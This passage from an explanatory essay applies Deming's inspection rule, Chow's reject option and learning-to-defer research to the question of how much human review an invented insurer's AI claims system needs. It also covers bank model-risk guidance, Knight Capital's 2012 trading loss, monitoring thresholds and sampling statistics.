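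Spare time also determines how quickly a department recovers from a surge. If handlers normally spend 80% of a 7.5-hour day on reviews and a storm doubles the number of claims for a day, each handler ends that day with 4.5 hours of unread files. A normal day has 1.5 spare hours, so the backlog takes three more days to clear. To review everything at 80% utilisation, the insurer would need 139 handlers, plus other work that can wait to fill their spare time.

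### Deming's all-or-none rule

Long before AI, factories faced a similar choice about how many incoming parts to inspect. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* that they should inspect all of them or none.

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *k*<sub>1</sub> the cost of reviewing one decision, and *k*<sub>2</sub> the cost of an error that gets through. Assume for now that reviewers catch every error. If a company reviews a share *f* of its decisions, picked at random, the average cost per decision is

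*fk*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *f*)*pk*<sub>2</sub> = *pk*<sub>2</sub> + *f*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *pk*<sub>2</sub>)

Only the last term depends on *f*. When *pk*<sub>2</sub> is larger than *k*<sub>1</sub>, the bracket is negative and every review saves money, so the company should review everything. When *pk*<sub>2</sub> is smaller, every review loses money. Reviewing half the decisions produces half the gain or loss, so it is never the cheapest choice. The break-even error rate is *k*<sub>1</sub>/*k*<sub>2</sub>.

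SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would break even if 1% of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. Each television had 60 circuits, so the tests wasted almost $18 per set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, which puts the break-even error rate at 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was cheaper.

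Unlike a circuit tester, claims handlers miss some errors. If they catch a fraction *s* of them, a review averts only *s* × *pk*<sub>2</sub> of harm on average, and the break-even error rate rises to *k*<sub>1</sub>/(*sk*<sub>2</sub>). The result for the insurer depends heavily on whether it counts the full $2,000 of harm from an error or only its own $200 share.

| | Insurer's own costs | Everyone's costs |
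|---|---|---|
| Harm from one error | $200 | $2,000 |
| Break-even rate if handlers catch every error | 2% | 0.2% |
| Break-even rate if they catch half | 4% | 0.4% |
| Daily benefit of full review, with 1% wrong and half caught | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Daily cost of full review | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Net result | Loss of $30,000 | Gain of $60,000 |

At error rates between 0.4% and 4%, full review is worth its cost for society but not for the company. The insurer's system is wrong 1% of the time, so it falls in that range. Full review would pay for itself only if the insurer bore at least $800 of the harm from each error, and legal liability is one way to make it do so.

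The catch rate matters as much as the cost of harm. With 1% of decisions wrong, full review benefits society only if handlers catch more than 20% of the errors. The software testers who refused fewer than 14% of dangerous commands would have fallen short. Faster reviews don't necessarily help. Cutting the time from five minutes to three lowers the cost of a review to $2.40, but if the catch rate also falls from 50% to 30%, the break-even error rate doesn't change.

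### The cost of wrong overrides

Reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. If they do this to a share *w* of the right decisions, and each wrong override costs *k*<sub>3</sub>, review pays when

*spk*<sub>2</sub> > *k*<sub>1</sub> + *w*(1 − *p*)*k*<sub>3</sub>

which puts the break-even error rate at

*p* = (*k*<sub>1</sub> + *wk*<sub>3</sub>) / (*sk*<sub>2</sub> + *wk*<sub>3</sub>)

The insurer's system makes 9,900 right decisions a day, so even a tiny *w* causes a lot of harm. We assume that a wrong override does $2,000 of harm, like any other wrong decision, and that handlers still catch half of the system's errors.

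| Right decisions overturned | New errors a day | Net result of full review for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Gain of $60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Gain of about $40,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 30 | About zero |
| 5 in 1,000 | 50 | Loss of about $39,000 |

In the last row, the handlers introduce as many errors as they remove, so the insurer spends $40,000 without reducing the total number of errors. Even a reviewer who is right 99.5% of the time about when to leave a decision alone isn't good enough to improve on a system this accurate.

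A cheap remedy is to have a second handler confirm each objection before it takes effect. Handlers in the last row object to about 100 decisions a day, so the extra reviews cost $400 a day. Half of those objections are right, and the second handler will block some of them, so the insurer should check that this step blocks more wrong overrides than right ones.

### How AI errors differ from faulty circuits

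Deming's rule is exact if each item has the same chance of being faulty, whatever the state of the others, and if the total cost is the sum of costs that arise in the same way for each item. The rule still holds if inspectors make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent too. When these conditions fail, the best policy can be to inspect only some of the items.

AI errors cluster, which breaks the first condition. If faults in a factory's circuits occur independently, finding one bad circuit reveals little about the next. But if an AI system misreads a report because a plumbing firm has changed its form, it will probably misread every report on that form. A handler who catches one of these errors can find dozens of others, so a review may be worth far more than the single decision it corrects.

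The error rate also drifts. A hard winter might bring so many unusual leaks that the system gets 5% of its decisions wrong. That is above 4%, so the insurer should now review everything, even counting only its own costs, but if it stopped all reviews in the summer, it can't quickly find out that the rate has risen. Deming foresaw this problem. SPC for Excel explains that under his rule, "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable. Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of manufacturing quality systems, examined several factory cases in 1985 and found that Deming's criterion worked well. The long-term aim was to improve each process until full inspection could stop, but in several cases full inspection stayed necessary indefinitely.

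Buyers of manufactured goods developed a practical answer to drift in an American standard, Military Standard 105D. Brown and Rutemiller's *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection under Military Standard 105D* describes it as almost universal in its day. The buyer tests a random sample from each delivery and rejects the delivery if too many items are faulty. After two rejections in five deliveries, the buyer applies a stricter limit, and returns to the normal one only after accepting five in a row. After accepting ten deliveries with very few faults, the buyer may test fewer items. If the strict limit is still in force after ten deliveries, the buyer stops sampling until the supplier improves the goods. The insurer could treat each day's water-damage decisions as a delivery, review more after bad days, and take the system off those claims if the trouble continues.

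Errors also differ in severity. The $2,000 is an average that covers both a wrongly refused $100 window repair and a family left without a habitable house. If handlers catch half the errors, the break-even error rate is 8% when a mistake would do $100 of harm and 0.04% when it would do $20,000. This is a good reason to review large claims even when the system rarely gets them wrong. But an insurer that ranks claims by its own losses will put large payments ahead of refusals that could do more harm.

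The second condition, that costs simply add up, fails because files queue. Sending one more file to a handler costs $4 whether the handler is nearly idle or at 95% utilisation, but at 95% it also delays the files behind it.

### Chow's rule

If some decisions are more likely to be wrong than others, the insurer can apply Deming's arithmetic to each decision separately. C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out in 1957 and 1970 that a machine should withhold its answer when the chance of a mistake exceeds *c*, the cost of withholding the answer divided by the cost of a mistake. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research that grew out of this idea.

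*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two answers, using *c* = 0.2 as an example. For claims, the system would pay those more than 80% likely to be valid, refuse those less than 20% likely, and pass everything in between to a person. The system only needs to place each claim on the correct side of each threshold, so it doesn't need to distinguish an 88% chance from a 96% chance, since it would pay either way.

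Withholding a decision costs the insurer $4 for the review and prevents half the expected harm, because handlers catch half the errors. So *c* equals *k*<sub>1</sub>/(*sk*<sub>2</sub>), the same break-even rate as before. The insurer should review every claim with more than a 4% chance of error if it counts only its own costs, and every claim with more than a 0.4% chance if it counts everyone's. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a *c* that can vary from case to case, which allows for files that take longer to read and mistakes that do more harm.

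Choosing which cases to review can make each review much more likely to find an error. Suppose the insurer has a risk score, and the 10% of cases it rates riskiest contain 60% of the errors. Those 1,000 cases contain 60 errors, an error rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 contain 40, a rate of 0.44%.

| | 1,000 high-risk cases | Other 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $4,000 | $36,000 |
| Errors caught, at a catch rate of 50% | 30 | 20 |
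| Saving to the insurer | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Harm averted in total | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Net result for the insurer | Gain of $2,000 | Loss of $32,000 |
| Net result for everyone | Gain of $56,000 | Gain of $4,000 |

Full review would cost the insurer $30,000 a day more than it saves. If the insurer reviews only the high-risk cases, it gains $2,000 a day and society gains $56,000 of a possible $60,000. This nearly eliminates the conflict between company and society without changing the law or anyone's motives. If handlers wrongly overturn even 1 in 1,000 correct decisions, reviewing the other 9,000 cases isn't worthwhile for the insurer or society.

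The work also shrinks to 83 hours, or 14 handlers at 80% utilisation. Each handler now sees about four errors a day instead of about one, which should make it easier to stay alert. All of this depends on the assumption that the score places 60% of the errors in the top 10% of cases. If it placed only 35% there, that group would have an error rate of 3.5%, and the insurer would lose money reviewing it.

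### Learning to defer

A claim that is hard for the software to decide may also be hard for a person. If the plumber's report is missing a page, the handler can do little better than guess, and the insurer would do better to ask the plumber for the page. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it assigns a fixed cost to handing over a decision, however well the person then decides it.

In an approach called "learning to defer", software passes a case to a person only when the person is more likely to be right than the software is. It learns when to do this from past cases that record the facts, the right answer, and the answer a person gave. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2018. Such a system is hard to train directly on its mistakes because small adjustments usually don't change whether an answer is right or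 wrong, so programmers use a smoother substitute measure of error. Part of the 2025 paper covers when doing well on the substitute guarantees few real mistakes, including when there are several experts to choose from.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the basic method ignores capacity and sends every case to the best decision-maker for it. If the handlers were slightly better than the system on every file, the method would give them all 10,000.

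Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, solve the problem for a company that has fixed the share of cases its staff can take. The staff should get the cases where their advantage over the AI is largest, which are not always those where the AI is least sure. Here are some invented accuracy figures for three kinds of difficult claim:

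| Claim | System right | Handler right | Handler's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report with a missing page | 55% | 57% | 2 points |
| Burst pipe or slow leak | 85% | 97% | 12 points |
| Storm damage to an old roof | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

The system is least certain about the missing page, but handlers with little time should start with the burst pipes. The company subtracts a "shadow price" from each decision-maker's expected accuracy and gives the case to whoever scores higher. It raises the handlers' price until their share of the work fits their capacity. Wu and colleagues found consistent gains in experiments with human answers, ordinary classifiers and language models, but they mainly compared the method with random assignment, which is easy to beat.

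### When the review queue is long

Reviewing a fixed share of cases is right only on average. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study this problem on social networks, where it is extreme. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every 4 million monthly posts. Lykouris and Weng note that platforms usually send a post to a person if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits. This overwhelms reviewers on busy days and leaves them idle on quiet days while the software makes avoidable mistakes. They propose referring a post only if the expected harm from leaving it to the software exceeds the harm from the delay, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. They mention that automating insurance claims poses the same difficulty.

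Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the idea to language models. Their system refers a question to an expert when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review + cost of congestion

The last term is the extra waiting that one more question causes for everyone behind it. As the queue lengthens, this extra waiting increases, and the system accepts more doubtful answers without review. In one simulation, raising the cost of waiting a hundredfold cut the share of questions sent to experts from 50% to 23% and accuracy from 91% to 81%. When a review cost more than an error, the system referred nothing, which is the "none" half of Deming's rule, and accuracy fell to 68%. When experts were slow, methods that ignored the queue had a full queue about half the time, and their avoidable costs were more than 200 times those of the best method that took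 the queue into account.

This efficiency can hurt customers, because a doubtful refusal would get a human review in a quiet week but not in the week after a storm, when the customer may need the money more. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) offers another way to shorten the queue. It models a customer-service chatbot that can spend more computing power on a case when staff are overloaded, which makes it more likely to settle the case itself. However, the model assumes that the company knows when the chatbot has failed. Customers will report that a router is still broken, but a wrongly refused claim looks the same to the company as a rightly refused one.

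Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a test in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared about 83% of healthy patients early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. The paper's system tracks whether a reviewer's recent answers were right and refers fewer cases when accuracy slips. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) plans referrals across the whole session. In its model, a reviewer's accuracy first rises with workload and then falls, so referring an easy case early can make the reviewer less accurate on a hard one later.

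Both methods beat ones that assume a reviewer's accuracy stays constant, but the tests used simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed set curves. A real insurer would often wait weeks for an appeal before learning whether a handler had been right. Saketos and colleagues make an even more generous assumption, that their experts never make mistakes. The 2026 research therefore supports varying the amount of review with the queue and the time of day, but its performance figures are a poor forecast of results in a claims department.

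### When the system is confident and wrong

All these methods depend on the system giving some sign that it might be wrong. A common test with language models is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Saketos and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question from small models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on school maths problems but nearly worthless on questions from medical entrance exams. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A company that reviewed only the disagreements would have missed all of those errors. Larger models may do better, but this contrast suggests that a company has to test its confidence measure on its own work. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier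 research in which Chow's rule also performed poorly when the probabilities were badly estimated.

The claim for the ruined kitchen floor could easily be one of these cases. Suppose a large plumbing firm adopts a new form, and the system reads its "joint failure" box as a slow leak and so makes 40 more errors a day, all in cases with low risk scores. The 1,000 high-risk cases still contain 60 errors and the handlers still catch 30 of them, so the review results don't change. But the error rate in the other 9,000 cases has doubled to 0.89%, and the high-risk group now contains 43% of all errors instead of 60%.

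Hendrickx and colleagues describe a partial defence. They distinguish ambiguous cases, where the evidence points both ways, from novel ones, which differ too much from the model's training data. A model's confidence can be very high on a novel case, so a separate filter should compare each claim with the training data before the model processes it. Such a filter might detect the new form if its layout is unusual, but not if the form looks familiar and only the meaning of a box has changed.

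Learning from reviewers' corrections doesn't solve the problem, because the company learns the right answer only for cases somebody reviewed. Saketos and colleagues tested a method that relied on the average accuracy observed so far at each level of confidence. If the first few answers at some level happened to be right, the method stopped referring questions at that level, so it received no more corrections that could reveal an overestimate. They ran it 100 times on the same set of maths problems, with 100,000 questions in each run. The avoidable loss ranged from the equivalent of 11 wrong answers in the luckiest run to 10,658 in the unluckiest.

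Their solution is to treat the system as less accurate than it appears until enough reviews prove otherwise, which removes most of the luck. But once a confidence level has passed the test, reviews at that level can stop, and the method assumes that accuracy never changes afterwards. The plumbing firm's new form would break that assumption. Lykouris and Weng put reviews that are useful for learning in a small, separate queue with priority over the rest, but their method also sends fewer cases there as its estimates become more certain.

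Some reviews therefore have to be random, so that any low-risk decision can be selected whatever its score. The insurer could pick 1% of its 9,000 daily low-risk cases. Those 90 reviews would take one handler a day and cost $360. They would also help the insurer estimate the system's overall error rate. Handlers shouldn't know which files were picked at random, or they may skim them, assuming nothing is wrong.

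With 90 random reviews a day and a catch rate of 50%, a handler would notice the first error from the new form after about five days on average, and could then search for every claim that used the form. The fault does $80,000 of harm a day, so halving the delay with a second handler on random review would avert about $200,000 of harm per fault. For society, the second handler is worth the extra $360 a day if such faults appear more often than about once every 18 months. The insurer bears only a tenth of the harm, so for it to benefit, the faults would have to appear about every two months.

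Random review is also the easiest kind to cut. In normal times, the first handler catches an error in their 90 files about once every five days. This saves the insurer an average of $40 a day, but the handler costs $360 a day. A manager who judges reviews by the errors they correct will see a loss of $320 a day and move that handler to the high-risk cases, where each review saves more than it costs.

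## Can validating the whole system replace reviewing its decisions?

The handler who reviews 90 randomly chosen low-risk files each day corrects only about one error a week, but the insurer can also use those reviews to estimate how often the system is wrong. System-level validation builds on this by testing and monitoring the system's performance over many decisions, without anyone approving each one. Validation can achieve much of what per-decision review does at a small fraction of the cost, and it is the only option when decisions come too fast for people to read. However, it is much less effective at protecting the individual whose case the system gets wrong.

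### What bank supervisors expect

US bank supervisors have published guidance on checking models since at least 1997, when they wrote about credit scores. For fifteen years the main text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance covers any method that turns data into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. A model can do harm because it is wrong, or because somebody uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

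The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced that text in April. It keeps the main ideas but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use such systems. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, came out in November. Following a recent executive order, it uses "super intelligence" for everything the government used to call artificial intelligence.

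| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion | Those the OCC examines, in proportion to size and risk |
| Systems | Quantitative models | Complex quantitative models, without generative or agentic AI | Mainly generative and agentic AI |
| Repeat checks | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes | Depends on the consequences and rate of change |
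| Force | Supervisors' expectations | Ignoring it brings no criticism by itself | No enforceable standards |

The written requirements have become looser, though supervisors can still act if poor handling of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. Regulators also now ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers for examiners. The invented insurer has other regulators, so none of this binds it, but it could follow the same steps.

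### Purpose and tests

The insurer first writes down what the system is for, such as assessing household claims of up to $20,000 from typed reports in English. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November framework, lists other things a bank may record, such as which data the system can access and when a person should review or suspend it. These limits matter because later tests cover only the use the testers had in mind. If a manager starts feeding handwritten reports into the system, the test results no longer apply.

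Testers start with held-out claims, which are old claims the model did not learn from. They should also try claims from a later period, since a model can do well on last year's claims and badly on this year's. They can change small details that shouldn't affect the decision and check whether it changes. If "the joint burst" leads to payment and "a burst joint" to refusal, the model is unstable. They can also write difficult cases, such as a plumber's report that mentions old damp in one room and a burst pipe in the next. An insurer that bought its system may not have access to the code or the training data, but it can still run all of these tests.

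The Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept held-out tests as a substitute for *back-testing*, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. A bank can back-test forecasts for the loans it made, because those borrowers repay or default, but not for the applicants it refused. Insurance claims are even harder to back-test, since no later event reveals whether a leak was slow or sudden. Somebody has to reopen the file and decide the claim again. Validating a claims system therefore still requires people to read files, but only a few hundred to measure the system instead of 10,000 to approve its work.

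### Effective challenge

In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC say that effective challenge depends on validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators have the right incentives when they have no stake in the model's approval and the bank pays them for the quality of their criticism. To be competent, they need to understand both the mathematics and the business. Their influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior managers. The regulators suggest testing influence by looking for a record of models that the bank changed because of validation. If an insurer's validators have examined 40 models and never changed one, the validators are weak unless the models are exceptionally good.

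People who use a model every day also notice its faults, but they challenge it selectively. The two agencies warned that users seldom question a result that benefits them, and may believe a model is safe because its results look favourable. A claims department will therefore complain mostly about wrongful payments, so somebody outside it has to challenge the refusals.

Formal reviews seem to find faults. Neely reports that in EY's September survey, 92% of the organisations that put AI deployments through formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. That suggests the reviewers had influence, though 47% of organisations surveyed had bypassed their own process at some point. The problems could be as minor as a missing document or as serious as a model that refuses valid claims. The survey also can't show that reviews prevented harm, because EY didn't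 follow similar deployments that nobody reviewed. EY has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells assurance.

### Approval by risk tier

A company with hundreds of systems can't examine them all equally closely. Under the April guidance, a model's *materiality* depends on its purpose and on how much its output affects the business. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it and watch for changes that would make it material. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying AI by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has been given and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance excludes most rule-based software, so a lookup list like Cigna's PxDx would probably fall outside it, regardless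 of how many claims were denied using it.

The insurer might use three tiers:

| Tier | What the system does | Who approves it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sends claims to the right department | Team manager | Entry in the inventory, yearly error count |
| Middle | Pays small claims | Independent validator | Held-out claims, monitoring of payments |
| High | Refuses claims or pays large ones | Committee, after independent validation | Difficult cases, tests on groups of claimants, staged release, rehearsed stop |

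A system's tier depends on whose losses the company counts. The Federal Reserve and its partners define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and a company could easily take that to mean its own finances. The insurer would then value a wrong decision at $200 instead of $2,000 and might put refusals in the middle tier. The November framework's factors include the effect on customers and whether the company can reverse the decision, which would move refusals to a higher tier.

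Tiers also don't help with systems that nobody has listed. In the EY survey, 26% of respondents said they couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. Even a listed system may be used before validation is complete, since the April guidance accepts that a bank may have an urgent business need for it. The bank should then restrict its use or monitor it more closely. This exception is sensible, but a company with a launch deadline could overuse it by treating most of its needs as urgent.

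### Staged release and monitoring

After approval, the insurer can first run the system silently. Handlers decide every claim without seeing the system's answer, and analysts compare the two sets of decisions. The system might then decide 1% of claims, or 100 a day. A common fault will soon show up in this limited trial, and at 1% of claims it will do about a hundredth of the damage it would do across all of them, but a rare fault may not show up. If the system misreads 1 claim in 1,000, a two-week trial at 100 claims a day has about a 25% chance of including no misread claims.

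Once the system handles everything, analysts watch for results outside an acceptable range. The Federal Reserve's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) refers to "predetermined thresholds". Setting them in advance matters because a manager who has promised savings to the board can find an innocent explanation for almost any bad figure after it arrives.

Suppose the system normally refuses 10% of claims, or 1,000 a day. If refusals varied only by chance, their standard deviation would be

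√(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30

An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off at 1,090 refusals a day. When the large plumbing firm's new form causes 40 wrong refusals a day, the total rises to about 1,040 and the alarm does not go off. But suppose that 1,000 of the claims are for water damage and that 100 of these are refused on a normal day. The standard deviation for that group is about 9.5, so a separate alarm for it would go off at 129. The new form raises the group's refusals to about 140, so the analysts would probably know on the first day.

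More detailed monitoring produces more false alarms. Chance alone would set off one such alarm about once every two years, so a hundred would produce a false alarm about once a week. Storms and holidays make real claims vary more than chance does, so the insurer would need wider limits and would find faults later. These alarms also detect only changes, so they would miss a system that has wrongly refused one group of claimants at the same rate since launch.

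Analysts should also track when handlers override the system. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, as a sign that the model needs rebuilding. An insurer that stops reviewing individual decisions altogether loses this information.

Research offers little evidence on how well such monitoring works in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit records and automatic checks that can block a faulty model from launch. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The tools often detected or documented a problem in one part of the process, but rarely connected it to a person who had to act. Knight Capital is an example of the harm that can follow when that connection is missing.

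### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software followed written instructions rather than a learned model, but it made decisions much faster than people could review them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the morning in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

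Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight's programmers wrote new code for a trading programme that began that day, and reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg back on. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders.

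Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at almost 1,500 trades a second. A person approving one trade a second without a break would have needed 46 days.

Knight had warnings, and its staff were monitoring trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. They also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too.

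Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at $2 million could therefore have acted almost immediately. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading strategies. The SEC also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

Knight had released the code in stages, a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A staged release is informative only if each stage does some of the real work, but the trading programme that would use the code hadn't begun. Knight could therefore learn little from the stages about how the code would handle the programme's orders.

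The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, its first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Like Zillow, Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake, and the prospect of losing that money hadn't made it careful enough.

The insurer has more time than a trading firm, but its system could still send a day's refusal letters before the first handler arrives. An alarm in the next morning's report would come too late for those customers. The insurer could instead use the water-damage threshold as an automatic limit. After the 129th refusal of the day, the system would hold the remaining letters until a person had looked at them.

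### Who can stop the system

Stopping the system also delays claims. If the insurer switched it off completely, its 14 handlers could decide at most about 1,260 of the day's 10,000 claims, even if deciding a claim took no longer than reviewing one. More than 8,700 customers would be left waiting each evening, so a manager would understandably hesitate. If the insurer can suspend water-damage refusals alone, the handlers get about 140 extra files a day, which is less than two people's work, so a manager is more likely to act in time.

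The November framework suggests that banks test how they would suspend and recover their more consequential systems. In a similar test, the insurer might discover that only its software supplier can suspend refusals, and only until the supplier's support desk closes at five.

A company can more easily hold back a product before launch, when no customer depends on it yet, than suspend one that settles 10,000 claims a day. Delaying the launch still disappoints colleagues and customers who expect the product.

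### What auditors look for

Under the April guidance, auditors generally don't repeat the validators' tests but judge whether the process is rigorous and whether staff follow it.

Knight's own reviews show how validating a system can go wrong. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Checking existing controls doesn't reveal which ones are missing. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders too.

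Audits find AI errors, but sometimes late. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. It is hard to know whether this is a good or bad sign for a company, because its AI made errors but its audits found them. If a company's auditors have found no errors, its AI may be accurate or the auditors may have missed them.

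### Does governance speed up deployment?

If companies need oversight to move fast, as some practitioners believe, all this work should help the insurer deploy AI sooner. The survey evidence is inconclusive. In 2025, EY linked real-time monitoring to better revenue growth and cost savings, but these don't measure deployment speed, and the link may not be causal. OneTrust's survey suggests the opposite, since nearly all of its respondents said that governance had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. But a delay to one project doesn't show how governance affects the average project, and a company that attempts riskier projects will probably have both more governance and more delays.

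A large company could test whether governance speeds up or slows deployment by introducing risk tiers in a randomly chosen half of its departments. It could then compare how long projects took in each half and how many needed repairs after launch.

Testing a system for longer before launch can be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Suppose the insurer's system has a fault that wrongly refuses 1 claim in 1,000. By delaying the launch for three weeks, the insurer can test 3,000 old claims instead of 500, which raises the chance of finding the fault from 39% to 95%. If the fault would otherwise last six months, the larger test prevents about 1,000 wrong refusals on average, saving the insurer $200,000 and society as a whole $2 million. But if people have to decide all 10,000 daily claims during the delay, at $4 each, the insurer spends $840,000.

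With risk tiers, the insurer can let the system make payments from the planned date and leave only refusals to handlers for another three weeks. The handlers decide 1,000 claims a day, which costs $84,000. The longer test is now worth its cost to the insurer if it believes the chance of such a fault is at least 42%, and to society if the chance is at least about 4%. Governance speeds up most of the deployment here because it separates what can go ahead from what should wait. Sending every system through the same committee would not have this benefit.

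### What 300 correct decisions prove

Suppose validators pick 300 of the system's decisions at random, experienced handlers decide the claims again, and they find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The error rate at which that chance falls to 5% is

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1%

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. A system with a higher error rate would pass the test less than one time in 20. For other sample sizes, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of decisions.

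The insurer's system is wrong 1% of the time, so it would pass the test about one time in 20 while making 100 errors a day. To justify stopping full review, the insurer needs a stricter test. If handlers catch half the errors and overturn no correct decisions, full review benefits society whenever the error rate is above 0.4%. Showing that the rate is lower takes about 750 decisions without an error. Even a system that was wrong once in 1,000 decisions would have less than a 50% chance of passing, so the validators would do better to take a larger sample and allow a few errors.

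This assumes that the people who check the sample recognise every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 300 decisions gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 2% instead of 1%. The insurer should therefore give them more time and information than an ordinary reviewer gets, and hide the system's answer until they have decided.

An insurer that only wants to know its overall error rate still has no reason to review every decision. At the usual five minutes each, checking a sample of 300 decisions costs $1,200, while reviewing a full day's decisions costs $40,000.

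### A group hidden in the average

The overall error rate can be accurate and still hide a serious problem. Suppose 2% of claimants have plumbers who write reports by hand, the system has always accepted these reports, and it gets 20% of those claims wrong.

| Claimants | Decisions a day | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With handwritten reports | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 60 | 0.6% |
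| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

A random sample of 300 decisions includes about six for these claimants and, on average, about one of the errors that affect them. There is a 30% chance that it includes none of those errors. Even if the system got all six decisions right, the 95% upper bound on the group's error rate would be 39%, so the sample provides almost no information about the group. If the validators find one of the errors, it will look like an isolated mistake.

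Once someone suspects that the system makes errors on claims with handwritten reports, the problem is easy to confirm. A sample of 300 such claims would contain about 60 errors and cost $1,200 to check. A random sample of all claims would need about 15,000 files to include that many with handwritten reports, and would cost $60,000 to check.

It is hard to know which group to test. Ten yes-or-no facts about a claim, such as whether the report is handwritten or the customer rents, divide claims into 1,024 groups. Checking 300 claims from each would cost about $1.2 million. Even if the system treated all the groups equally, about 50 would look worse than average by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The insurer also might not record the fact that identifies the group being treated worse.

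The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that the purpose of back-testing is "to test the model, not individual forecast values". The same is true of the other tests. If validators proved that the insurer's system was wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, ten people a day would still get a wrong decision, and the proof wouldn't show who they were.

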